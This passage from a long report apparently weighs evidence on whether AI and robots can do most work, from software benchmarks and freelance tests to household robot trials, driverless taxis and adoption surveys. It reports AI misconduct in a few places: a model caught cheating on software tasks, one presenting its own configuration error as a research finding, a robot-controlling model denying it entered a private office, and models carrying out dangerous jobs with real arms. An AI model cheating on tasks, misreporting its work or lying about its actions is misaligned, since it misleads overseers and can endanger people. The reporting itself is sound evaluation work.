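Equal multiples of time also do not always represent equal progress. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed the results of 26 AI systems on 228 tasks and found that 30-minute tasks were only slightly harder for AI than two-minute tasks, while beyond 30 minutes difficulty rose steadily. Going from a three-minute horizon to a 30-minute one was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours. Both are tenfold increases, so comparing multiples overstates the early gains relative to the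 recent ones.

Outside software and similar work, a task's length is a poor guide to whether AI can do it, so a 16-hour horizon in software doesn't mean that AI can do half of all 16-hour jobs. On the Remote Labor Index, the Center for AI Safety found that models did no worse on projects that took freelancers longer. Mertens and colleagues found that success declined only slightly with length. They fitted the same kind of curve as METR, and a tenfold increase in task length lowered the log-odds of success by only 0.27, compared with about 1.35 for Opus 4.5 on METR's tasks. With a slope of 0.27, a model with a 50% horizon of 16 hours would have an absurd 80% horizon of less than half a second.

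A model can also appear to complete a task by cheating. METR caught GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, cheating on software tasks more often than any other public model it had tested in the same setting, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AISN #76*. If testers miss the cheating, they will credit the model for work that would be useless to a customer, like the bathroom picture.

### Are the tasks too tidy?

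Brand and Burnham argue that even very high scores on the Remote Labor Index, GDPval and APEX-Agents would not show that AI can take over whole jobs, because the tasks are too self-contained. The AI receives one set of instructions, works alone and hands in the result, whereas employees ask what the boss meant, remember what went wrong last time and know what particular clients dislike. They expect AI that earns high scores to change office jobs much as AI has changed programming, with people doing less of the work themselves and spending more time assigning and checking it.

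The Remote Labor Index partly answers this objection. Its briefs and files come from projects that freelancers actually sold. Freelancers often work for strangers and get little background, so a self-contained project is quite realistic for them. The index also shows that tasks can be hard even when their instructions are complete. In February its instructions were as complete as GDPval's, but the best model scored 4% because the work needed good pictures, sound and 3D models. Scores have risen about tenfold since then, so models are overcoming at least that difficulty.

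But the chosen projects don't test the main point of the objection, because the team excluded work that needs direct contact with the client and projects with incomplete materials. An AI that scored 100% would have shown that it can carry out a clear brief, but not that it can help a client who says only that the logo should feel "more confident".

Epoch AI tried to fill this gap by testing models on its own staff's work. It gave six models 11 realistic tasks, including designing graphics and drafting short research articles (Mantell and Stewart 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). The models had to gather context and use tools as an employee would. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye 2026) reports that the best two, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the requirements on average. Hong and colleagues still considered every task a failure, because Epoch would have rejected the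 work or sent it back for revision.

The mistakes were often failures of judgment. GPT-6 Astra ran an experiment on other AI models but set the limit on the length of their responses too low, so 22% of the runs produced no answer. It then presented the missing answers as an important finding about the models. Fable 5.1 put far too much into a chart, even though it had plenty of examples of Epoch's style.

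In a follow-up, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six models, including those two. None met the standard Epoch sets for its employees. Fable 5.2 can thus satisfy a reasonable client on about two in five freelance projects and still fall short as a colleague, roughly as Brand and Burnham's objection predicts.

Eleven tasks at one research organisation are a small sample, and the way they were chosen understates what AI can do. Hong and colleagues removed a simple chart-making task because Fable 5.1 usually got it right the first time, and Epoch now partly automates that work. If testers drop tasks once AI can do them, the remaining tasks will always make AI look less capable than it is.

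Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* examines records of how OpenAI and Google use AI internally and finds that models handle much shorter tasks in real research work than forecasts based on METR's figures suggest. It includes little data from Anthropic, whose models lead the Remote Labor Index, so the finding may not hold for the best systems.

Informal evidence also suggests that models can cope with vague instructions. The blog One Useful Thing's *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI* describes a trial in which its author told Fable 5.2 to launch a business that would make at least $20,000 in a year and take 20 minutes of his time a month. The model considered 22 ideas and chose a newsletter telling equipment salespeople which parks and water projects local governments were planning. To write the first issues, it read the public agendas of 201 cities and counties. This was an impressive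 response to a vague request, but the business would succeed only if enough people paid to subscribe.

Epoch's objection weakens predictions about jobs more than it weakens the claim that machines can do most of what people want. Someone who wants a floor plan does not need a machine that could do an architect's whole job. Many of the things people want are self-contained once described, including most of the 15-minute computer tasks in the earlier example of a household's week. The objection matters more for longer work, where finding out what the client wants is part of the job. Such work makes up many of the hours in the middle version of the claim.

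### Which stage has computer work reached?

Most kinds of computer work in these tests have reached the demonstrated stage, but few are close to dependable.

| Type of work | Best evidence | Stage |
|---|---|---|
| Letters, summaries and other short texts | Usable without edits over 70% of the time in 2025 | Demonstrated |
| Simple charts | Usually right first time; Epoch partly automates them | Demonstrated, close to dependable |
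| Software | 50% horizon of at least 16 hours, but much shorter at 80% | Demonstrated; dependable at most for short tasks |
| Spreadsheet analysis | 62.5% of questions right five times out of five | Demonstrated |
| Logos and sound effects | Some passed as professional work in 2025 | Demonstrated |
| Architecture, 3D models and animation | Fable 5 failed the published examples; Fable 5.2 probably passes some | Probably demonstrated in part |
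| Designing tests for AI | METR's staff found no AI design useful | Not demonstrated |
| Work with clients, or over many months | The Remote Labor Index leaves it out | Largely untested |

Some of this work may already be affordable. In July, the Center for AI Safety limited spending on Fable 5 to $150 per project. If every attempt by Fable 5.2 cost that much, each accepted project would cost about $363, including the failed attempts. That is more than the freelance projects' median price of $200 but less than their average of about $600. Experience with AI judges suggests that a person would still have to find the acceptable 41%. Costs also vary a lot between models. According to IBTimes UK, OpenAI estimates that GPT-6.2 Astra beat Fable 5.2 on another test of professional work at about 5% of the cost per task.

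The weak version of the claim requires only one success on each of more than half the kinds of computer task. AI has already passed that mark on the written tasks and GDPval, if the samples are representative. Fable 5.2 would need to complete 22 more projects to pass half on the Remote Labor Index, and other models may already have completed some of them. The weak version therefore looks likely to come true well before its 2031 deadline, unless the work that testers leave out is both a large share of what people want and much harder for AI.

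## Tests of robots on physical work

The middle and strong versions of the claim also require machines that can scrub, carry, cook and build. Testing these machines takes more effort than testing software because somebody has to reset the room after every attempt. Many researchers therefore test a simulated robot in a simulated room, where it can fail thousands of times without breaking anything. Its successes are weaker evidence than a real robot's, however, because real towels slip and crumple in ways that a simulation only approximates.

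### How a robot model learns from demonstrations

Most robot models learn by imitation. A person first does the job by operating the robot by remote control, often hundreds of times, while a computer records the camera images, the positions of the robot's joints and the person's commands. Developers then train a neural network, a program with millions or billions of adjustable numbers, on these recordings. The network receives the images, the joint positions and an instruction such as "put the cup in the sink", and predicts the person's next commands. The training program repeatedly adjusts the numbers to bring the predictions closer to the person's actual commands. After training, the predicted commands drive the robot's motors, typically about a second of movement at a time.

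Copying is harder when there are several good ways to do a job. If half the demonstrators approach a cup from the left and half from the right, the average of their movements goes straight into the cup and knocks it over. Many recent models avoid this with a method called flow matching. During training, the computer blends the person's movement *a* with random noise *n*:

*x* = (1 − *t*) × *n* + *t* × *a*,

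where *t* runs from 0 (all noise) to 1 (the person's movement). The network sees *x*, *t* and the camera images, and learns to predict *a* − *n*, the direction from the noise to the movement. To act, it starts from fresh noise and follows its own predictions in small steps until it has a complete movement. Some starting points lead to a grasp from the left and others to one from the right, but few lead to the useless average.

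The network has usually learned something about the world from other data before it is trained on demonstrations. In July 2023 Google announced RT-2, a language model that could also interpret images and had been trained to output robot actions. Understanding AI's *How Google taught LLMs to control robots and started a robotics boom* describes a test in which researchers put a can of Coca-Cola near photographs of celebrities and told the robot to move it to Taylor Swift. The robot did so, although she appeared nowhere in its robot data. The model had learned from the internet what she looked like and from demonstrations how to move a can. Engineers call this design a vision-language-action model, and most of today's robot models use it.

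Imitation works badly when the demonstrations contain no mistakes. Robot Learning Collective, an independent team that won the 2025 BEHAVIOR Challenge for simulated household robots, had 200 successful demonstrations of each task. Its robot would miss an object, close its gripper on nothing and carry on, because no demonstrator had needed to open the gripper and try again. The team added a rule that opened the gripper whenever it closed completely, and the robot began to recover. Training one model on all 50 tasks also helped, because the robot could use what it learned in one task to pick up something it dropped in another.

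### How a general model can drive a robot

A frontier model learns mostly from text and pictures, but it can control a robot if engineers give it a way to send commands. To pick up a cup, the model receives a picture from the robot's camera and writes a short program, which might move the right hand ten centimetres forward and close the fingers. Ordinary control software converts these commands into joint movements and keeps a humanoid balanced. The model then gets a new picture, checks whether the cup is in the hand and writes the next program. It can save code that worked and reuse it.

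Language models used to play a smaller part in controlling robots. In Google's SayCan, from 2022, a language model split a job such as cleaning up a spill into steps, and separate robot software carried them out. GPT-6 Astra can specify the gripper's exact positions itself, according to Understanding Robots' *OpenAI’s Astra model is shockingly good at robotics*, but the model stops for seconds at a time to work out its next movement, which is too slow for most physical jobs. Anthropic's *Claude plays robotics* (Berman, Ilie and colleagues, 2026) tested several levels of control, from commands for individual motors to more general instructions, on simulated robots, an arm and a real four-legged robot.

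In *HomeBody*, Gu and colleagues (2026) gave Astra a library of ready-made skills for a real humanoid, including walking to a place, picking something up and opening a drawer. The system also stored pictures of what the robot had seen. In an unfamiliar kitchen, the robot collected coffee bags, threw away spoiled milk and juice, and fetched medicine that it could not see when asked. The films of these jobs show that the method can work, but they don't show how often it does.

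Researchers disagree about whether general models will replace specialised ones. Chong Zhang of ETH Zurich told Understanding Robots that a single large model might do both the reasoning and the movement well. Zeyu Shen of Princeton pointed out that Astra reacts too slowly to sudden changes. It is also too large to run on board, so a robot would probably still need a small model of its own to keep moving if the internet connection failed.

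### The dispute about dexterity

Rodney Brooks, a roboticist who co-founded the company behind the Roomba vacuum cleaner, argued in his 2025 essay *Why Today's Humanoids Won't Learn Dexterity* that the leading humanoid robot companies are collecting the wrong data. They plan to train robots on videos of people working, but videos leave out touch. A human hand has about 17,000 receptors that respond to light pressure, vibration and slipping. Brooks described an experiment in which a person with numbed fingertips took about four times as long to light a match, although their eyes and muscles worked normally.

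To lift a wet glass from a sink, for example, we grip just hard enough to hold it and tighten our fingers when we feel it slip. A camera shows the slip only after the glass has moved, and the hand often blocks the view. Brooks also argued that AI learned to handle speech and images only after engineers had spent decades finding good ways to record and process them. Nobody has done the same for touch, so in his view more video will not solve the problem.

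In September 2025 the roboticist Benjie Holson set 15 household challenges for humanoids, from opening a door with a round knob to buttoning a shirt and hanging it up. He expected them to take years. Scientific American's *He built the ultimate test for humanoid robots* reported that the company Physical Intelligence completed 11 of them within months. Teleoperation also gives researchers a reason for optimism. The people who control robots remotely to record demonstrations usually can't feel what the robot touches, and they often work through a simple two-fingered gripper, yet they complete many chores. A model with the same cameras and gripper could in principle do as well.

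By the same argument, touch or better hands may be essential for some tasks. On the BEHAVIOR tasks that its robot never completed, Robot Learning Collective usually found one step that required great precision. Human teleoperators often failed that step too, so a better model alone may not fix the problem. Figure, a Californian company that makes humanoids, has put touch sensors in the fingers of its latest robot and cameras in its palms, according to Genbeta's *Brett Adcock, CEO de Figure AI y joven gurú de la IA* (2026). At least one of the companies that Brooks had in mind therefore does not rely on distant cameras alone.

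Brooks is probably right about delicate work, such as threading a needle or changing a dressing on sore skin. His argument applies less to the chores that people in the BEHAVIOR-1K survey most wanted to hand over to robots, since scrubbing a floor takes little finesse.

Robot training data are scarce even when they leave out touch. Language models could learn from text that people had already written for other reasons, but somebody has to produce robot demonstrations on purpose. The BEHAVIOR Challenge (2026) supplies 20,000 demonstrations covering 100 tasks. They total 1,950 hours, roughly what one person works in a year.

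### Household chores in simulation

In the 2025 BEHAVIOR Challenge, a simulated two-armed robot had to move around house-like scenes and complete 50 household tasks, which took 6.6 minutes on average. The organisers tested each leading entry ten times per task on arrangements the teams hadn't seen. Robot Learning Collective's winning model completed 62 of its 500 attempts (12.4%). With partial credit, it scored 26%.

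BEHAVIOR Challenge's *Challenge Leaderboard* ranks entries by partial credit, called the Q-score. The organisers consider this a smoother way to compare models, and it does distinguish between models that rarely finish anything. But it can exaggerate the differences that matter to a householder, as the table shows for the 2025 contest and a newer test by Artificial Analysis. In the contest, SimpleAI Robot came third with much less partial credit than the winner, but finished almost as many chores.

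| Simulated test | Team or model | Success rate | Partial credit |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| BEHAVIOR, 2025 | Robot Learning Collective | 12.4% | 26.0% |
| BEHAVIOR, 2025 | Comet (NVIDIA) | 11.4% | 25.1% |
| BEHAVIOR, 2025 | SimpleAI Robot | 10.8% | 15.9% |
| Artificial Analysis, 2026 | GPT-6.2 Astra | 61% | 71.0% |
| Artificial Analysis, 2026 | Claude Fable 5.2 | 43% | 57.5% |
| Artificial Analysis, 2026 | GPT-6.2 Sol | 41% | 53.7% |

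The 2025 BEHAVIOR Challenge results are now a year old. For 2026 the organisers doubled the number of tasks to 100 and planned to announce the winners on 4 November, but they had posted no results on their website as of 17 November. The 2026 rules also say that the organisers will limit how long a model may take over each action, which could rule out general models that pause to reason before acting.

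The two tests in the table used different tasks, so the rise from 12% to 61% does not measure a year's progress. Artificial Analysis' *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026) gave nine general models control of a simulated Unitree G1, a humanoid with three-fingered hands. Each model practised each of ten tasks five times, kept the notes and code it had written, and then made ten scored attempts in new rooms.

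Only some of the ten tasks are chores; others include playing a tune on a toy piano, adding on an abacus and making a winning chess move. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in every attempt at four tasks: the piano, the abacus, a conveyor-belt task and walking across a room without disturbing packages. Those four account for 40 of its 61 successes. It completed only 21 of its 60 attempts at the other six tasks, or 35%. None of the nine models got any laundry into the washing machine, and together they loaded a dish into the dishwasher in five of 90 attempts.

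Laurente-Ticong reports in *OpenAI Leads a Humanoid Robot Benchmark* that grasping was the main difficulty. Every time a model got a box onto a shelf, the robot had pressed the box between its palms instead of holding it with its fingers. In a separate trial, seven of the nine models broke a dish at least once, even though the instructions said it was fragile. These results fit Brooks's view of hands better than the view that robots mainly lack intelligence.

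But general models are improving quickly. GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in early September, scored 46.1 in partial credit, 25 points below the version that led the November table. Claude Fable 5.2 scored nearly twice as high as Fable 5.1. Artificial Analysis did not train any of these models on its tasks, so the gains presumably come from better general abilities, such as judging distances and writing code.

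### Why single movements do not add up to a job

Another simulated test separates planning from working within the limits of a robot's body. Robots' Last Exam, released on 28 November 2026, tested nine models on 16 complete jobs from settings such as cafés, shops and warehouses. In one version, the models controlled free-floating grippers and a camera they could move anywhere. Fable 5.2 completed five jobs, Claude Opus 5.5 two and GPT-6.2 Astra one. In the other version, they controlled a simulated two-armed robot with ordinary limits on its reach, and none completed any job, according to Kiến Thức's *AI vẫn bất lực khi điều khiển robot làm trọn vẹn công việc*.

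Fable 5.2 did much better on short, separate tasks, completing 46 of 80. Long jobs are harder partly because errors add up. LADDER, a test from NVIDIA and the Bulgarian institute INSAIT, asks models to carry out several actions in a row. Fakti's *Technology giant NVIDIA and Bulgarian INSAIT have created a new platform* reports that the best models complete about a third of the chains of eight to ten actions. If failures are independent, as in the earlier laundry example, each action in a chain of nine succeeds about 89% of the time. To complete 95% of the chains, a model would need each action to succeed 99.4% of the time. A robot that can notice and correct its own mistakes could complete as many chains with a lower success rate per action.

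Specialised robot models are not clearly ahead of language models. One of the leading robot models on LADDER can move a single object but almost never completes five or more actions in a row. On NVIDIA's leaderboard of simulated tasks, a language-model agent succeeded in 86% of 3,000 attempts, while the best vision-language-action model succeeded in 49%.

Rankings like these depend heavily on the choice of tasks. GPT-6 Astra was briefly first on RoboDojo, a set of 42 simulated tasks, because it did very well on those that needed general knowledge, such as arranging number tiles to form the largest possible number. It struggled with precise work, such as putting tubes into a rack, where the best robot models beat it. Understanding Robots' *Why testing robot models is even harder than testing LLMs* concludes that adding a couple more precise tasks could have put another model first. A household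 robot needs both skills. To put away wine glasses, for example, it has to know where they go and carry them there without breaking them.

### Trials with real robot arms

Trials on real robot arms are more convincing because the arms have to deal with friction, poor lighting and worn parts, but these trials are usually small. NVIDIA's *How to Evaluate General-Purpose Robot Policies for Real-World Deployment* calculates that a robot that succeeds in 90% of 70 attempts could have a true success rate anywhere from about 80% to 96%. The largest published comparison of this kind that gives a success rate across many tasks is RoboChallenge, a set of 30 everyday tasks on real machines. In January 2026 the Chinese company Spirit AI announced that its model led RoboChallenge with a success rate of 50.33%, according to People's Daily Online's *Chinese AI startup tops global embodied intelligence benchmark*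 (2026), though this result may already be dated.

Success rates also don't measure how fast a robot works. If testers allow ten minutes, a robot that always needs nine gets the same score as one that needs a few seconds. In *PhAIL*, Arkhangelskiy (2026) instead records how long each attempt takes to succeed and plots the share of attempts that have succeeded by each moment. From this he calculates how fast a model works relative to a person teleoperating the same robot in the same setup. This is fairer than comparing the robot with a person's bare hands because the model and the person use the same gripper, so a large difference in speed must come mostly from the model.

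The first PhAIL trials tested robots on a job that warehouses need done thousands of times a day, moving items one by one from one box to another. PhAIL ran four robot models hundreds of times each on the same arm, without telling the people running the trials which model was in control. In April 2026 the best model achieved 5% of human throughput and needed a person's help about every four minutes, according to PhAIL's *Nebius Build Berlin* (2026). With about 15 interruptions an hour, it would be simpler for the person to move the items. The models tested were openly available, and the best private ones may be much better.

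Robocurve, a company that tests robots, has tried general models on inexpensive real robot arms. In one set of September trials, GPT-6 Astra completed 60 of the 97 jobs it attempted, Claude Fable 5.1 completed 34 of 80, and the robot model MolmoAct2 completed 6 of 71, according to Tom's Hardware's *AI-controlled robot arms attempted harmful tasks 97% of the time*. Overheating arms ended 25 of the 300 trials, a problem that simulations can easily miss.

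Another Robocurve trial shows how much the software around a model matters. Astra had to make two arms stand three bottles upright. With the original controls, it succeeded in five of ten attempts. The attempts took a median of 16.6 minutes and cost an average of $164.34 each in AI processing, according to Laurente-Ticong. Robocurve then kept the same model but let it adjust the speed of the arms and send several commands without waiting for a new model response each time. Astra succeeded in all ten attempts, which took a median of four minutes and cost an average of $12.72 each. Counting failed attempts, the cost per success fell from about $329 to $12.72.

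$12.72 is too much to pay for standing up three bottles, but a 96% fall from a change in controls suggests that current prices are a poor guide to later ones. Ten successes in a row do not show that the robot is dependable, since a robot with a true success rate of 74% would do this about one time in 20. Robocurve would need 59 successes in a row to rule out a rate below 95% by the same standard.

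### Figure's trials in 30 homes

The strongest evidence from real homes comes from Figure, a company with a commercial interest in the results. Adcock (2026), its chief executive, announced on 17 September that Figure had tested its humanoid robot in 30 rented homes in the San Francisco Bay Area without any new training. The robot tidied living rooms, folded towels and made beds. Figure says the robot completed 56% of its attempts.

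Figure gave its robot no partial credit, according to Wallstreetcn's *Figure租了30套房，让机器人挨家“考核家务*. The robot passed the tidying test only if it put away all 13 to 15 toys, and a bed passed only if the pillows and cover were in place and flat. An attempt also failed if a person stepped in even once for safety. If the tidying attempts succeeded at the overall rate of 56%, and each toy was an independent chance to fail, the robot put away about 96% of the toys. Many parents would be happy with that, so the success rate may understate how useful the robot is for this chore.

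Figure calls its results "zero-shot" because the homes, toys and bedding were new to the robot, but it had collected training data for each of the three chores elsewhere and used a separate fixed version of the model for each. The 56% therefore doesn't measure how the robot would do on a chore it hadn't trained for, such as cleaning the oven. The homes were rentals, so presumably no children or pets were around during the tests. Gulf News' *Robot walks into 30 stranger homes* notes that outside experts have not reviewed the results. Figure says that nobody has solved general humanoid robotics, according to Market Business News' *Physical AI takes robots into factory pilots and home trials*.

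Figure's comparison between two versions of its model may matter more than the 56%. Both learned the chores from the same data, but one had first trained on Index, Figure's large collection of recordings of human behaviour. The version without Index succeeded in only 9% of attempts. This suggests that robots can learn a lot from people who aren't controlling a robot, which would make data much less scarce. Figure says Index grows by about 35 minutes of recordings every second, equivalent to 2,100 people recording continuously. The comparison counts against a sweeping version of Brooks's argument, though handling towels and soft toys is not a hard test of a robot's sense of touch.

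Figure's robots do better when the job never changes. In a parcel-sorting contest that Figure staged, a person sorted 12,924 parcels in ten hours and the robots sorted 12,732, according to CzechCrunch's *Rozjel už čtyři miliardové firmy*. The robots then continued for another 90 hours. Some viewers suspected that people were controlling the robots remotely, which Adcock denied. If he is right, the robots worked at 98.5% of the person's speed, far above the 5% in the PhAIL trials, presumably because Figure had prepared them for this one job.

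### Safety when a model controls a body

A robot's success rate on a chore can miss harm it does along the way. *Helpful, Honest, and Harmless Robots* (Bhamidipaty, Robson and colleagues, 2026) tested five of Anthropic's Claude models in six everyday situations. The models nearly always behaved well when they read about a situation and answered in text, but they often misunderstood their surroundings when they controlled a simulated robot in the same situation. Claude Haiku 5.5 brought a toddler a knife in 30 of 100 runs. Fable 5.1 denied having entered a private office in 62 of 100 runs, although it knew or suspected that it had.

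The two failures may need different remedies. A model that fails to recognise a knife or a toddler needs better vision, but better vision would not be enough to prevent the denials, because they were dishonest. Bhamidipaty and colleagues designed the situations to bring out failures, so the rate of three in ten is not an estimate of how often household robots would hand out knives. But the experiments do show that a model's good behaviour in conversation is poor evidence that it will behave well when controlling a robot.

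Robocurve found something similar in a September safety test with real robot arms. The test covered five dangerous jobs, including putting a screwdriver in a toaster and mixing containers labelled bleach and ammonia. Fable 5.1 refused every time to stab a baby doll. On the other four jobs, Fable and Astra went ahead in 158 of 160 trials, according to Tom's Hardware.

Blocking certain words won't solve this, because the danger often depends on the robot's surroundings. In GRASP Lab's *What it will take to make AI-enabled robots safer*, George Pappas, a researcher at the University of Pennsylvania, gives the example of hot water, which is fine to pour into a mug but not onto someone's hand. A robot that occasionally pours hot water on someone's hand is not dependable, even if it always succeeds at tidying.

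### How close robots are to dependable work

Real robots have demonstrated many separate chores, including folding towels, making beds, washing windows and standing up bottles. Much of the evidence for household chores comes from the companies that built the robots. The evidence is thinner for most other housework, including cooking a whole meal. Success in simulation can show that a model has learned the steps of a task, but not that a real robot hand can carry them out. Robots that care for people must meet a higher safety standard, and none of these tests measures whether they do.

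No robot in these tests does any household chore dependably yet. Ordinary conditions can also surprise testers. Understanding Robots reports that Fauna Robotics had taught its robot to walk on almost every surface when an unusually rough carpet tripped it up, and the company then bought more carpets. Robots are closer to dependable at work that never changes, such as sorting parcels. Factory robots and driverless taxis are also closer to dependable, because their makers can restrict their surroundings or task.

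Some firms plan to have people help with jobs their robots can't do alone. For example, 1X is taking orders for its $20,000 home robot, NEO, and owners can arrange for a remote expert to supervise such jobs, according to Market Business News. Customers may be happy with this, but those jobs would not count towards the middle version of the claim, which requires machines to work without anyone stepping in.

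For that version to come true by the end of 2036, robots' failure rate on Figure's three chores would have to drop from 44% to 5%. Robots would also have to become that reliable at enough cooking, cleaning, repairs and paid manual work that, together with work at computers, it made up more than half of the hours of work people want done.

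## What happens when the technology is put to use

Driverless taxis are robots that already carry paying passengers, so they are a good case for comparing tests with everyday use. Millions of trips expose failures too rare to appear in tests in 30 rented homes, and fares show what people will pay. But use also depends on laws, habits and how many cars factories have built, so usage records are harder to interpret than test scores.

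### Driverless taxis, from demonstration to service

In 1987 a van that the German engineer Ernst Dickmanns had fitted with cameras and computers drove itself along an empty motorway. Twenty years later, six driverless vehicles finished the Urban Challenge, a race held by the American military research agency DARPA, in which they shared the streets of a disused air base with human-driven cars. Google started the project that became Waymo in 2009. In *Four Time Scales for Technology Development and Deployment*, Brooks recalls a 2012 ride in one of the project's cars, which went onto a motorway and returned safely to the office.

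Waymo opened rides with nobody at the wheel to the general public in the suburbs of Phoenix in October 2020, eight years after Brooks's 2012 trip, when a passenger might reasonably have thought the problem was solved. It had started charging the public for rides there in December 2018, but an employee usually sat behind the wheel.

| Stage | Milestone | Year | Years since previous row |
|---|---|---:|---:|
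| Demonstrated on an empty motorway | Dickmanns's van | 1987 | – |
| Demonstrated in town traffic | DARPA Urban Challenge | 2007 | 20 |
| Dependable in one area | Waymo's driverless service near Phoenix | 2020 | 13 |
| Affordable to many passengers | Fares within about a third of Uber's | 2025 | 5 |
| Widespread | Not yet | – | – |

The last two dates in the table are matters of judgment. Phoenix has wide roads and little rain, so a service that was dependable there in 2020 might not have been dependable in Boston. In 2025, an average Waymo ride in San Francisco cost $20.43, against $15.58 for Uber, according to the price comparison app Obi. Many people paid the difference, but the fares may not cover the cost of providing a ride, which Waymo's owner, Alphabet, does not publish.

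In February 2026 Waymo reported more than 400,000 rides a week in six American metropolitan areas, about twice as many as a year earlier. Uber, which operates worldwide, was arranging more than 30 million trips a day, over 500 times as many as Waymo. Brooks says Waymo is now licensed for about 4,000 vehicles in San Francisco, a figure he calls tiny compared with the number of cars in the city.

Waymo's driverless cars have a good safety record. In 2025 the company's own researchers published a study in *Traffic Injury Prevention* covering 56.7 million miles with nobody at the wheel. Compared with human drivers in the same cities, the cars had about 85% fewer crashes that caused serious injuries and 92% fewer that injured pedestrians. Waymo has an obvious interest in the result, but regulators require it to report crashes, so outsiders can check much of the data.

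Even 56.7 million miles of driving is too little to show whether the cars kill fewer people than ordinary drivers do. About 1.26 people die on American roads for every 100 million miles driven, so ordinary drivers would average fewer than one death over 56.7 million miles. A fleet would need to drive about 240 million miles without any deaths to show, with 95% confidence, that its rate was lower, and only large-scale use can provide that much driving.

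Use also reveals failures that test designers may not think of. During a power cut in San Francisco in December 2025, many Waymo cars stopped at junctions where the traffic lights had gone out. The cars sometimes ask remote staff to confirm what to do, and the requests came in faster than staff could answer them. The car Brooks rode in dropped him off somewhere other than his house, although he had spent more than 20 minutes on the line with customer support.

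Driverless taxis therefore come close to meeting the standard in the middle version of the claim, but a strict judge would not count trips where a person had to help.

### Brooks's four time scales

Brooks thinks that people make bad predictions because they confuse four processes that take very different lengths of time:

- A new research idea takes ten to twenty years to reach a really solid laboratory demonstration, and sometimes much longer.
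- Hype can take an idea from obscurity to the daily business press very quickly, and fades when the next idea comes along.
- Getting from a well-engineered product to mass adoption typically takes 20 years or more for software, and longer for hardware.
- Reshaping the world economy takes more than 50 years of continuous use at scale.

His main example for software is the operating system Unix. Bell Labs began developing it in 1969, and a free version, Linux, followed in 1991. Every computer science graduate student had heard of Linux within five years, but Microsoft didn't adopt it until 2012. Linux now runs most of the computers behind websites and billions of mobile devices.

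Driverless taxis fit Brooks's scheme fairly well. The 20 years from Dickmanns's van to the Urban Challenge match his estimate for research, and the taxis are still rare after six years of driverless service. Not enough time has passed to test his figures for mass adoption or for the economy.

But the scheme leaves out the step between a solid demonstration, where Brooks's research period ends, and a well-engineered product, where his adoption period begins. That step matters most for the middle version of the claim, and it took driverless taxis 13 years. If household robots took as long, counting from Figure's trials in 2026, they would become dependable in 2039, three years too late. One case is a weak basis for a forecast. A robot that folds laundry may need less time because it can make mistakes that would be unacceptable in a car. But it could also need more, because homes have no lane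 markings and each family keeps its things in different places.

### ChatGPT as a counter-example

ChatGPT spread much faster than Brooks's figure for software would suggest. OpenAI released the chatbot on 30 November 2022, and the bank UBS estimated that it had 100 million monthly users two months later. By July 2025 it had about 700 million weekly users, roughly a tenth of the world's adults, according to OpenAI's *How People Use ChatGPT* (2025).

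People took up ChatGPT quickly partly because they already had everything they needed to use it. It ran on existing phones and computers, the basic version was free, and nobody needed permission from an employer or a regulator. A driverless taxi service, by contrast, needs cars, depots, licences and cleaners.

Brooks can fairly reply that the research behind ChatGPT was slow. He traces it to a mathematical model of neurons published in 1943, and says the work took sixty years and people declared it dead many times. His reason for expecting slow adoption also applies mainly to businesses, which have to change their practices to use new software, while a person can ask ChatGPT for a recipe without reorganising anything.

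When a reader suggested that the cycles were getting shorter, perhaps 10 years instead of 20 to 50, Brooks answered that people had made this mistake in all his other examples. His answer is a reason for caution, but it doesn't account for 700 million users in under three years. His adoption figures seem sound for machines and for software that requires a company to change how it works, but they are too long for software that individuals can start using on their own.

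### How much firms use AI and what they get from it

The US Census Bureau regularly asks a large sample of firms whether they use AI. In September 2023, 3.7% of firms said they used it to produce goods or services, and by August 2025 the share was 9.7%. The bureau then began asking about AI in any part of the business. On this broader question, the share rose from 18% to 22% in eight months, according to figures in the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis's *Preparing workers for an uncertain AI future* and Alex Tabarrok's *AI and Employment* (both 2026). The jump from 9.7% to 18% is a poor measure of growth because the broader question produces higher figures.

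Reported AI use is much higher in surveys of workers. The recruitment company Adecco surveyed more than 40,000 workers worldwide and found that 74% used AI at work in 2026, up from 64% in 2025, according to the Bangladeshi newspaper Prothom Alo. The Census survey counts firms, most of which are small, while Adecco counts workers, many of whom work for large firms. Employees may also use chatbots without their bosses knowing. Neither survey distinguishes between using AI to check spelling and handing over whole projects to it.

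Most firms in a survey of nearly 6,000 executives reported little measurable impact from AI so far, despite its widespread use. Nick Bloom, a Stanford economist who advises the freelance marketplace Upwork, conducted the survey with colleagues and describes the result in an Upwork press release (2026).

Mert Demirer, Leon Musolff and Liyuan Yang found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180% but software releases by only 30%, and that downloads did not rise correspondingly, according to MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* (2026).

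A bottleneck could produce a gap of this size. Suppose that coding takes up a share *c* of the work behind a release, that AI makes coding 2.8 times as fast (a rise of 180%), and that everything else takes as long as before. Releases would then rise by a factor of

1 / (1 − *c* + *c*/2.8).

This equals 1.3 if *c* is about 36%. So the finding is consistent with programmers spending about a third of their effort on coding and the rest on deciding what to build, testing it and getting approval. The gap could also have arisen because the extra code was less useful. Since downloads were flat, another possible explanation is that few people wanted the new programs.

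The credit insurer Coface and a French research group, the Observatory for Threatened and Emerging Jobs, studied job vacancies in France since ChatGPT's release. IT-Online's *AI and employment* (2026) reports that in the third quarter of 2026, each extra 10 percentage points of exposure to AI was associated with 12.4% lower growth in vacancies, compared with less exposed jobs in the same sector. The figures for Germany and Sweden were 10.8% and 10.2%.

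The researchers found no significant relationship before ChatGPT's release, which makes AI a plausible cause, but they do not claim to have proved it. Firms might also stop hiring accountants because they expect AI to do the work soon. Vacancies that disappear for this reason are evidence of managers' beliefs about the technology, which may be wrong.

### What happened to freelance work

Freelance marketplaces should show the effects of AI sooner than ordinary employment, because clients hire for one job at a time and can stop whenever they like. The Remote Labor Index's projects came from one of these marketplaces, Upwork, so Upwork's records show what clients do with similar work outside a test.

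Within eight months of ChatGPT's release, postings for the writing and coding jobs most exposed to automation had fallen by 21% compared with less exposed jobs, according to a study in *Management Science* described by Search Engine Journal. Postings for writing jobs fell most, by about 30%, according to IT Business Net's *The Future Of Work And The Laptop Lifestyle* (2026).

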